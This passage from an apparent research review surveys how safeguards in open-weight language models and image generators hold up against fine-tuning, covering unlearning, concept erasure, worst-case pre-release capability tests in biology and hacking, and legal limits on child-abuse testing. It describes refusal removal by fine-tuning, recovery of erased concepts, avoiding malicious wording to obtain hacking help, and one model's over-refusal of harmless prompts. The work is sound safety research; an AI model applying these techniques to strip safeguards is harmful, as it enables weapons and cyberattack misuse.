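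The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ strongly affects how long the defense lasts. When the researchers rewarded large errors on the forbidden subject, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, where the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible words, hindered the attacker for all 64 steps.

The attacks raised TAR's accuracy on the biology questions only from 28.1% to 35.2%, so it held up far better than RMU, which reached 64.9%. But TAR lowered the model's general-knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%. The average loss across the three subjects tested (biology, chemistry and cybersecurity) was 10.6 percentage points.

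The 35.2% is also an average over 26 attacks, and an attacker needs only one that works. TAR was less reliable against some attacks that differed from those used in its training.

Hossain and colleagues later tested a TAR model that its designers had published. Before any tampering, it scored about 18% on their general knowledge test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from real mistakes. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it slightly reduced the average score on one and had no effect on the other two.

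They had more success against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 steps and data with only 2% harmful examples. After tuning, a related method, Booster, cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such methods may therefore be useful against accidents, such as a company fine-tuning a model on data that happens to contain a few harmful examples.

### Concept erasure in image generators

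For image generators, the counterpart of unlearning is concept erasure, which changes a trained generator so that it no longer depicts a chosen thing. An early and much-tested method is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023. It needs no pictures of the unwanted concept, because the original generator already contains what the method has to push against. As Zhu and colleagues set it out, ESD first computes a target,

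$$\hat{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t)\big],$$

and then trains the new network to match it by minimising

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t, c) - \hat{\epsilon}\, \rVert^2\right].$$

As before, $z_t$ is a noisy compressed picture and $\epsilon$ is a network's prediction of the noise in it. The word to erase is $c$. The original network's prediction is $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t, c)$ with that word as the prompt and $\epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t)$ with no prompt. The difference in brackets is the word's contribution to the prediction. ESD multiplies this contribution by a strength $\eta$ and subtracts the result from the prediction with no prompt.

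Suppose the original network predicts noise of 0.5 for one number in the compressed picture without a prompt, and 0.8 with the prompt "Van Gogh", so the prompt adds 0.3. With $\eta = 1$, the new network's target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which shifts the prediction away from the style by the same amount that the prompt originally shifted it towards the style.

Some other methods edit the weights that connect the prompt to the image, so that the generator treats "nudity" like an empty prompt. Others retrain the text encoder. Zhu and colleagues argue that most of these methods erase a word instead of an idea, so prompts that describe the same thing differently may still produce it. Their method alternates between searching for such descriptions and erasing them.

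### Erasure and picture quality

Erasing one thing often makes other pictures worse. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 methods for erasing nudity, violence and horror. They measured success by the erasure proportion,

$$\text{EP} = \frac{N_{\text{original}} - N}{N_{\text{original}}},$$

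where $N_{\text{original}}$ and $N$ are the numbers of pictures with the unwanted content before and after erasure. If the original generator produces 400 such pictures and the altered one 60, the proportion is 0.85. A generator that produced nothing but grey noise would score a perfect 1, so the researchers also measured picture quality and how well pictures matched 10,000 ordinary captions.

In a benchmark of erasure methods for image models, more effective erasure often lowered overall image quality. Most methods benefited little from more training data. Training against hostile prompts made erasure considerably more robust, but the benchmark tested robustness only with prompts, so its results are a poor guide to what happens after fine-tuning.

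Suppressing a harmful capability can also damage a closely related harmless one. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, by Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues, studies how to stop image generators from writing offensive words in pictures, such as on a shop sign. It tests AURA, an existing method that weakens the parts of a network that respond to toxic language. AURA distorted harmless words nearly as much as offensive ones (2.20 versus 2.56 on a measure of spelling changes), so it would also misspell the text on an ordinary poster.

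### When an erased concept returns

People can undo concept erasure without meaning to. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned it on four pictures of a dog. When the guns were erased with ESD, the fine-tuning raised the success rate of prompts for a gun from 2% to 24%. It also raised the success rate of a program that searched for prompts that would still work from 20% to 51%, but lowered that of a different search program from 47% to 24%.

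Li and colleagues then looked for where in the model the erasure would last longer. Image generators contain many attention heads, components that relate parts of the prompt and the picture. Fine-tuning barely changes some of these heads, and if erasure has altered them, fine-tuning tends to move them back towards their original state. Their method, SHACE, therefore leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and makes the erasure elsewhere. After fine-tuning on the dog, prompts for a gun succeeded 6% of the time, compared with 34% when the same method changed all the heads.

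The explanation is less convincing than the result, because leaving alone either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones brought the rate down to 4%. Choosing the stable heads helped against searched prompts, but most of that advantage existed before the fine-tuning. SHACE may work largely because it changes less of the network.

Deliberate relearning is harder to prevent, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor any existing method of this kind offers a general guarantee against it. *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models* (2024) simulates later fine-tuning during erasure, much as TAR does for language models. *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that this approach also impairs legitimate fine-tuning. Its own method restricts the erasure to changes that do not interfere with the concepts to be kept. This takes about six minutes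 on a consumer graphics card, compared with about two hours on a more powerful one for meta-unlearning. The paper says that later fine-tuning cannot undo the result, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' assessment.

*GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the longest resistance to fine-tuning. The method alternates between training the generator normally on safe pictures and training it on unwanted pictures to predict the noise badly and to make its activations resemble random noise. Scrambling the activations matters because a generator with poor outputs may still compute useful activations, from which fine-tuning could quickly rebuild the concept.

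The team tested GIFT on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by fine-tuning the model on pictures that GIFT had not used. With ESD, Van Gogh's style returned by step 100. With GIFT, the model produced noise until about step 600. It then began to copy the training pictures but still could not paint a new subject, such as a cat, in the style. For sexual images, the team reports noisy or failed pictures at 500, 1,000 and 2,500 steps.

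GIFT did less damage to safe concepts than an earlier method, IMMA, which blocked relearning but made the generator worse at learning anything. Abdalla and colleagues caution that GIFT may still harm safe concepts that look similar to the erased one, that they erased only one concept at a time, and that better attacks might defeat it. The attacks also used few pictures, since the team had only 40 sexual images and used some of them for the defence. If each step used one picture, 2,500 steps would have repeated each more than 60 times. So much repetition may teach a generator to copy the pictures more than it teaches the concept, so more varied pictures might have given a different result.

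### Comparing the durability figures

The table lists results for each type of safeguard. The language models all have 8 billion parameters, and the image generators about 1 billion.

| Safeguard | What it suppresses | Further training | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Harmful answers | 5 attacks | 72.5% of harmful attempts succeed | Tamirisa and colleagues |
| Refusal training, hardened against an edit | Facts about film directors | 8 steps | Model refuses 20% or less | Proud and Fram |
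| RMU | Biology proxy | 26 attacks, mostly 500 steps | Accuracy rises from 31.2% to 64.9% | Tamirisa and colleagues |
| RMU, one layer | Perl | 8 examples | At least half of the lost performance returns | Proud and Fram |
| Circuit breaking | Harmful answers | 5 attacks | 84.8% of harmful attempts succeed | Tamirisa and colleagues |
| TAR | Biology proxy | 26 attacks, mostly 500 steps | Accuracy rises from 28.1% to 35.2% | Tamirisa and colleagues |
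| TAR | Harmful answers | Worst of 9 attacks, 40 settings each | Harmfulness of 0.76 (0.88 without TAR) | Hossain and colleagues |
| ESD | Van Gogh's style | 100 steps | Style returns | Abdalla and colleagues |
| GIFT | Van Gogh's style | About 600 steps | Only noise until then, copies of training pictures later | Abdalla and colleagues |
| GIFT | Sexual images | 2,500 steps | Noisy or failed pictures | Abdalla and colleagues |
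| SHACE | Guns | 4 pictures of a dog | Success rate rises from 0% to 6% | Li and colleagues |

A step can use one example or hundreds, and can change the weights a little or a lot, so GIFT's 2,500 steps do not make it five times as durable as a safeguard that lasts for 500. Even the gap that Casper and colleagues describe may be smaller than it looks, because they give the designers' figures in examples and the outsiders' in steps. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps use 9,600 examples.

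The studies also differ in what they count as recovery. Those on language models check whether the model answers questions correctly or complies with requests, while Abdalla and colleagues tested whether an image generator could apply a style to a new subject. The results also depend on the attack. If a generator's ability to depict guns has been suppressed, fine-tuning it on images of a dog is a much milder test than fine-tuning it on images of guns would be. Hossain and colleagues searched for the most damaging settings and reported the worst case, whereas Tamirisa and colleagues averaged over a fixed set of attacks. Abdalla and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested their own methods, and designers may not search as hard as outsiders for an attack that works.

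None of the figures measures cost directly, and as with filtered models, even thousands of steps may be cheap.

### Whether the capability is still there

The leading explanation for these failures is that training meant to suppress a capability hides it without removing it. The model still contains most of what it learned, and the safeguard only blocks the usual way of reaching it. Further training can then restore the capability mainly by removing the block, because the model has little to relearn.

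After its ability to draw guns had been suppressed, an image generator regained it through training on pictures of a dog. This is strong evidence that the suppression left the knowledge in the model, because pictures of a dog cannot teach a generator what a gun looks like. *Deep Ignorance* reports a similar result for circuit breaking, where training on unrelated encyclopedia text undid the safeguard.

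Some researchers have looked for the hidden knowledge without restoring it. Proud and Fram trained a model to refuse 159 geography questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. When they asked it, yes or no, whether each of several possible answers was right, it picked the right answer 90.8% of the time, provided that answer was on the list. This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because a much smaller model had supplied the lists, and over all 159 questions its most frequent suggestion was right slightly more often than the larger model's choice.

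The results with RMU are clearer. Edits to a late layer cut accuracy at ranking possible completions to between 47% and 60%, but the models still identified every correct answer in the yes-or-no format. The edits also did too much other damage to be usable, so even an edit that damaging can leave facts in place.

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result for a secret planted in a language model. After various edits to suppress the secret, one to three steps of training on it brought it back. This fast recovery is weak evidence by itself that the secret had remained in the model, since a short secret may be quick to learn from scratch. But a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, still detected the secret perfectly after the main edit.

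The timing of suppression also seems to matter. In experiments by Glarou and Jaggi, medical knowledge was harder to restore by fine-tuning when it had been suppressed during pretraining than when it had been unlearned afterwards. This fits the idea that late training only hides what the model has already learned.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, accept that a model can hide information but dispute what follows from it. They prove that the amount of information left in a model does not by itself determine how fast the model relearns. One of their examples is a model that consists of a single number, starting at 0. A harmful example pulls the number towards a secret value, either +1 or −1, and each later harmless example pulls it back towards 0. If each pull covers a tenth of the distance, then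 after 20 harmless examples the number is

$$\pm\, 0.1 \times 0.9^{20} \approx \pm\, 0.012.$$

The sign still reveals the secret, so the model has lost no information, but relearning takes almost as long as it would from 0. In a second example, constructed to show the opposite, a model contains no information about the target and still learns it in one step.

Rosati and colleagues re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models, whose developers had filtered the training data. Before fine-tuning, Rosati and colleagues rescaled some of the weights without changing any output. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, the rescaled filtered model answered 69.3% of its training questions correctly, compared with 58.5% without rescaling and 68.9% for the unfiltered model. They conclude that the filtered models' resistance to fine-tuning was an artefact of how their weights were scaled.

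That conclusion is too strong, because the rescaled filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one on questions outside the training set (54.0% against 60.0%), although the gap is uncertain with only three runs of each. The models also trained on questions from the same multiple-choice test, on which picking the longest answer raises the score, so some of the gain may reflect test-taking habits. The original study fine-tuned its models on far more text and used stricter tests. Still, the rescaling took little compute and made relearning noticeably faster, so a developer cannot conclude that a model will be slow to acquire knowledge just because it lacks that knowledge now.

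## Testing a language model before its weights are released

Neither filtering nor later suppression reliably keeps a dangerous ability out of a language model, so a developer considering publishing the weights has to find out what the model can do. The usual safety test, which counts how many harmful requests the finished model refuses, doesn't show this. It makes sense for a hosted model because all its users get the version the company tested. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers judged recent open-weight releases in much the same way, although a determined attacker has no reason to use the model as shipped.

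Suppose a model refuses 99 of 100 dangerous questions. Once someone trains the refusals away, it answers all 100, and the danger depends on how good the answers are, which the refusal rate doesn't measure.

In a worst-case test, testers alter the model as a capable attacker might, then measure what the altered version can do. The result depends on how capable they assume the attacker is. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Such an attacker could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and to be better at the dangerous subject. The second change need not be malicious, since fine-tuning a model for ordinary biology or security work can also make it more useful for harm.

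### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI's August 2025 test of gpt-oss-120b appears to be the first of this kind that a large developer published. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to find out whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open-weight models can do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in creating a known biological threat.

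The team first trained a copy of the model to stop refusing requests, which cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. The model practised biology tasks with a web browser and specialist material, and cybersecurity on 264 hacking puzzles.

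The main comparison was with o3, a closed-weight model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that does not refuse. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

After the training, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on the risks of biotechnology, ran four more tests. The trained model did about as well as o3 on average on these tests, and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser.

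One of OpenAI's tests, a set of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, shows why the alteration matters. Experts score about 20% on it. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version scored higher than the experts. The altered model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made training material specifically for that weakness.

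The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest of the open-weight models in biology. But the researchers had not fine-tuned the other three, so this comparison underestimates what an attacker could do with them and exaggerates what gpt-oss adds. A fairer comparison, though no longer a worst-case one, used all the models as released and gave gpt-oss no browser. On most tests, at least one of the other models scored as well as gpt-oss or nearly as well.

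The cybersecurity training achieved little. On puzzles from professional competitions, the improvement was within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help much either, since the trained model left it unused in 74% of attempts. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints.

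Most of the failures came from wasting time on slow commands, giving up on promising approaches, or guessing, which had little to do with hacking. An attacker can partly make up for these mistakes by trying again, and Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional puzzles given 367 attempts at each. Someone searching a program for flaws on their own computer could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk detection.

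OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain, and Wallace and colleagues write that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". They also warn against relying only on comparisons with existing models, because a series of releases that each add a little capability could together make open-weight models dangerous.

Other developers have since adopted parts of this approach. Before releasing its Inkling model in July 2026, Thinking Machines trained versions of it not to refuse requests. In August, the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). British and American government institutes now also test leading open-weight models, but their published tests mostly use the models as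 released.

### Thinking Machines' tests of Inkling

Inkling accepts text, images and sound, and writes text. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the company tested it and a smaller version, Inkling-Small.

The company's own tests of Inkling covered dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, requests for harmful content, and misuse of the model as an agent that uses tools. Because Inkling accepts several kinds of input, the testers also gave it harmful prompts and similar harmless ones as text, pictures and sound, in 17 languages.

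Four outside organisations had early access to the model. Scale AI tested for general misuse, and Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users and children. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage by the model. Thinking Machines reports that none of them found abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open-weight models make possible. It also reports that those who assessed the model's safeguards did not find them meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models.

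The company then fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. These versions gave no new uplift on the weapons and hacking tests and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

This is a weaker worst-case test than OpenAI's. As the company describes it, the fine-tuning removed refusals but was not meant to make the models better at biology or hacking. The test therefore estimates what someone gets by removing the safeguards, not what a skilled attacker with a large budget could build. The company also published no scores from its tests of dangerous abilities, so outsiders can't check how close Inkling came to other models.

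The conclusion is still plausible. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling solved 63.8% of the tasks in a command-line test, while GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released a month earlier, solved 82.7%. Hacking uses many of the same skills. But if a developer compares its model only with those people can already download, the standard gets easier to meet each time a competitor releases a stronger one.

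The card gives scores for refusals. On hostile prompts in a test called FORTRESS, Inkling scored 78.0%, GLM-5.2 71.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 36.0%. The closed-weight Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%, but it scored only 55.1% on harmless prompts, apparently because it refused many reasonable requests. Inkling scored 95.9% on the harmless prompts. On another refusal test, StrongREJECT, all nine models in the card scored between 98.0% and 99.8%, too close to rank them.

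### Knowledge questions, laboratory problems and hacking tasks

The easiest tests of dangerous ability to run are multiple-choice questions. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a well-known set from 2024, covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity with questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the biology questions.

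To see how much this matters, suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and picks the longest answer to the rest. If the trick works equally well on the questions it doesn't know, its score is

$$s = k + 0.46\,(1-k).$$

If 46% of a model's guesses are correct, a score of 60% means that it can answer 26% of the questions without guessing. If it guessed at random, 25% of its guesses would be correct, and the same score would mean that it can answer 47% without guessing. A model may also select a correct answer from a list without being able to produce it.

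Laboratory questions test knowledge that is harder to look up. For OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench test, scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures that they had carried out themselves and that were not available online. They then introduced a mistake, described what would go wrong, and asked for the cause. The test has 52 procedures with three questions each. Twelve experts answered one question per procedure, and OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores as its threshold. A model that passes can give useful advice on a failed experiment, but a person still has to follow the advice. In the novice trial, people with strong models struggled to do that.

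In cybersecurity, testers can have a model attempt attacks itself. The simplest tasks are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the model must break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. ExploitBench is more demanding. It gives the model 41 real, already patched flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores it on how much control it gains over the program.

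A cyber range is a simulated network that the model has to attack from beginning to end. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a range called The Last Ones. It has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

The harder tasks now distinguish between models much better than written questions do. The table shows percentage scores from *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

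| Test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 92.9 | 95.5 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 90.4 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME) | 99.5 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 |
| Capture the flag (CTF-Archive) | 65.6 | 70.5 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) |
| Exploit development (ExploitBench) | 57.2 | 40.7 | 38.1 | 21.4 | not given |

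On the science questions, the five models score within about five points of each other, and most of their margins of error overlap. On ExploitBench, the best model scores more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. A developer who looked only at the science questions would think the open-weight models had caught up.

Even cyber ranges become too easy as models improve. By July 2026, the best closed-weight models reached step 28.5 of The Last Ones on average, which leaves little room to measure improvement. AISI has since introduced new ranges with stronger defences, and neither of the two models whose results it published in December had beaten the hardest one.

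It is harder to tell which biology tests still work, because recent assessments of open-weight models include few scores for biological ability. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biology questions but measured only whether it answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct. Under that measure, a confident, detailed answer would count as a failure of the safeguards even if it was useless.

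### What GLM-5.2 can do and what it refuses

Reports appear to disagree about whether GLM-5.2 has working safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that the model refused most malicious hacking requests.

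The difference probably comes from the requests. CAISI wrote 30 questions with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known ways of getting round refusals. CAISI then gave it ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve the same kind of work but state no bad intention, and it refused none. A model that has learned to recognise criminal-sounding language will still help anyone who avoids using it.

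SaferAI also placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in cybersecurity and biology. But Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish testing it in cybersecurity, so the basis for comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus in that domain is unclear. Refusals are a good sign for a hosted model's safeguards, but they make the model's ability harder to measure.

CAISI avoided this problem by running two sets of tests. It measured ability using versions of the closed-weight models without their usual filters, and refusals using the filtered versions available to the public. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters in both sets, as it would on a user's own machine. CAISI did not train away any model's built-in refusals, so it did not test the worst case.

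To compare models that have taken different tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability $\theta$ and each task a difficulty $\delta$, and chooses the values that best fit the record of successes and failures under the rule

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}},$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model completes the task. On CAISI's charts, 400 points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. If one model completes a task half the time, a model 400 points higher completes it ten times out of eleven. The rule treats hacking as a single ability, which hides the difference between a model that is fairly good at everything and one that is excellent at one dangerous skill.

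By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed-weight model released four months earlier. AISI tested it separately and got a similar result. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months before, and on the longer ranges it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, it cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6.

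### Newer open-weight models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 overtook GLM-5.2 within weeks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a few days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the best closed-weight models achieved on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

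*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they compare a model with its filters to one that users can run without any. The comparison fairly reflects what misusers face, but it does not show that Claude's weights would resist misuse any better if people could download them.

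In October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). According to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), it did so by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model did about as well on three new cyber ranges as Claude Mythos 5, a closed-weight model from June. AISI did not have to alter the model or trick it into helping. The model refused no requests, and each successful attack cost about $42 (Martin, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, 2026).

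Nobody can say how much removing data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training set affected its hacking ability without comparing it to a version trained with that data. The removal may still have made the model worse at hacking than it would otherwise have been.

### How a test can mislead

A low score may only mean that the testers did not get the model to perform as well as it can. Getting a model to do so is called elicitation, and small details affect it. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower in mathematics without an answer format that Z.ai recommends. The model scored 21% on ExploitBench in one government report and 24% in another. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' results and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

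OpenAI put much more effort into testing gpt-oss, but its tests still left gaps. The training data used in the tests was small and contained no examples of newly discovered flaws in real software. The team didn't try training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original data, which might have helped an attacker more than the training they chose. They also tested a nearly finished version of the model, not the exact file that people would download.

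Proxies can overstate or understate the risk from a model. The Last Ones has a deliberate route for the attacker, has no defenders, and does not penalize setting off alarms, so a model that completes it might still fail against a well-run company. Biology tests break a project into separate questions, most of them harmless. A model could answer each one well and still be of little use for the whole project. It could also help with a step that the test leaves out, in which case a low score would understate the risk.

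Some of a model's limits disappear when people build better software around it. When GLM-5.2 got stuck at step 11 of The Last Ones, AISI could not tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The distinction matters because other researchers have improved results with programs that track progress and divide a job among several agents. Most of gpt-oss's failures at hacking were also of this general kind. A developer can test a model with the tools that exist before release, but the weights will still be available when somebody invents better ones.

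An estimate of how much a model adds to existing risk can become outdated as other models improve. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's comparison made any progress in the simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, an open-weight model completed a 32-step attack on its own, though in a different simulated network. An attacker with today's tools can probably get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI measured, but the model adds less to the total risk than it did at release, because the same attacker can now download a much stronger one.

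## Testing an image generator when some tests are illegal

OpenAI could test gpt-oss by asking it about biological threats because a written answer in the company's files hurts nobody. A developer cannot test an image generator for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the same way, because a model that fails the test produces CSAM. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt point out that creating CSAM is itself harmful, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it.

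In many countries, making such an image is also a crime, whatever the reason. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal even if an AI model generated them. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce CSAM, extreme pornography or AI-generated intimate imagery. Developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked.

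To test a generator for intimate imagery of adults, a developer could in principle ask volunteers for permission to use their photographs, but a child cannot consent to this.

### Lawful substitutes

Most developers have to test lawful outputs and infer from them whether a model can produce illegal ones. They can use a proxy, such as a child wearing glasses, or test the component concepts separately. Thorn suggests that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult should count as able to produce sexual images of children (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*).

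Testing the components separately is quick. Almost any generator that draws people can draw children, so the result usually depends on whether the model also draws nude adults. If it does, the combination is probably possible, but the test doesn't show how often the model would produce it or how realistic the pictures would be.

The component test also cannot detect a safeguard that blocks only the combination. If a developer fine-tunes a generator to return a blank image when a request combines children with nudity, but it still draws children in ordinary scenes and lawful pictures of nude adults, the test result would be the same before and after that training, however well the training worked. Conversely, a generator that cannot draw nude adults would pass, although someone could add that ability by fine-tuning.

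Tech Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises companies to imitate how offenders misuse a system while staying within the law. These aims conflict for image generators because some of the tests are illegal. Pfefferkorn told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" and know that their adversaries do not.

A developer can also pass some of the work to an organisation that is legally allowed to handle the material. In the United States, NCMEC is the only group with federal authorisation to do so, according to Mithani. Thorn relies on such partners, so when one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from people who are allowed to store and review the images. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, said this slows the work down, and that Thorn would do more testing itself if it knew which parts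 were legally risky. A developer who wanted to check a generator after every round of fine-tuning would face the same delay each time.

### Authorised testing in the United Kingdom

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to the relevant crimes. That power took effect on 29 June 2026, but a tester faces the same legal risk as before until both Houses of Parliament approve the regulations and the government authorises that tester.

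According to the Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), an authorised tester could examine whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether a technology could be used for that purpose. An authorised company could check before release whether its own generator can create such material. An authorised charity could examine whether a model shared by offenders had been altered to create it, and the regulations could let the charity possess that model, which a new offence will otherwise forbid.

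The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, change or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover its costs. The regulations may also make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Parliament votes on the regulations but not on individual authorisations, because the Home Office wants to approve new testers quickly. In the House of Lords, the minister promised "strict mandatory operational safeguards", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that the government also planned a group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal images and support testers who might find the work distressing.

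An earlier version of the bill covered only CSAM image generators. In November 2025 the government extended it to extreme pornography, AI-generated intimate imagery and other kinds of child sexual abuse, including advice on grooming. Grooming advice is mainly a concern with language models, so the law may help their developers too.

The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* describes the intended testers as technology companies and child-safety charities. The Act does not require developers to apply. Digital Watch's *UK moves to curb AI-generated child abuse imagery with pre-release testing* reports that Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a British children's charity, welcomed the change but said testing should be mandatory. The defence applies only to British crimes. A company that trains and tests its models in another country must still comply with that country's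 law, even if people in Britain download the weights.

### The United States and the European Union

When Mithani wrote in September 2025, no federal law protected companies or researchers who tested whether a model could generate CSAM. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its law on possessing CSAM, but a state cannot protect anyone from federal prosecution.

Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour, a law that would let technology companies test their models without fear of prosecution. The Justice Department could act sooner by publishing a letter that promises not to prosecute them. In 2022 it adopted a similar policy for people who look for security flaws in good faith. The president could also issue an executive order, but a later administration could withdraw the order or the letter. The department could make private agreements with individual companies, but Pfefferkorn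 thinks this would not work for a whole industry.

Offenders might pose as testers to abuse an exemption, so Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. That would leave out independent researchers, who have done much of the published work on open-weight generators. Britain's plan to approve testers individually could include them, if the government chose to. Pfefferkorn has also met a political objection in Washington, where some people see protecting testers as a favour to large technology companies.

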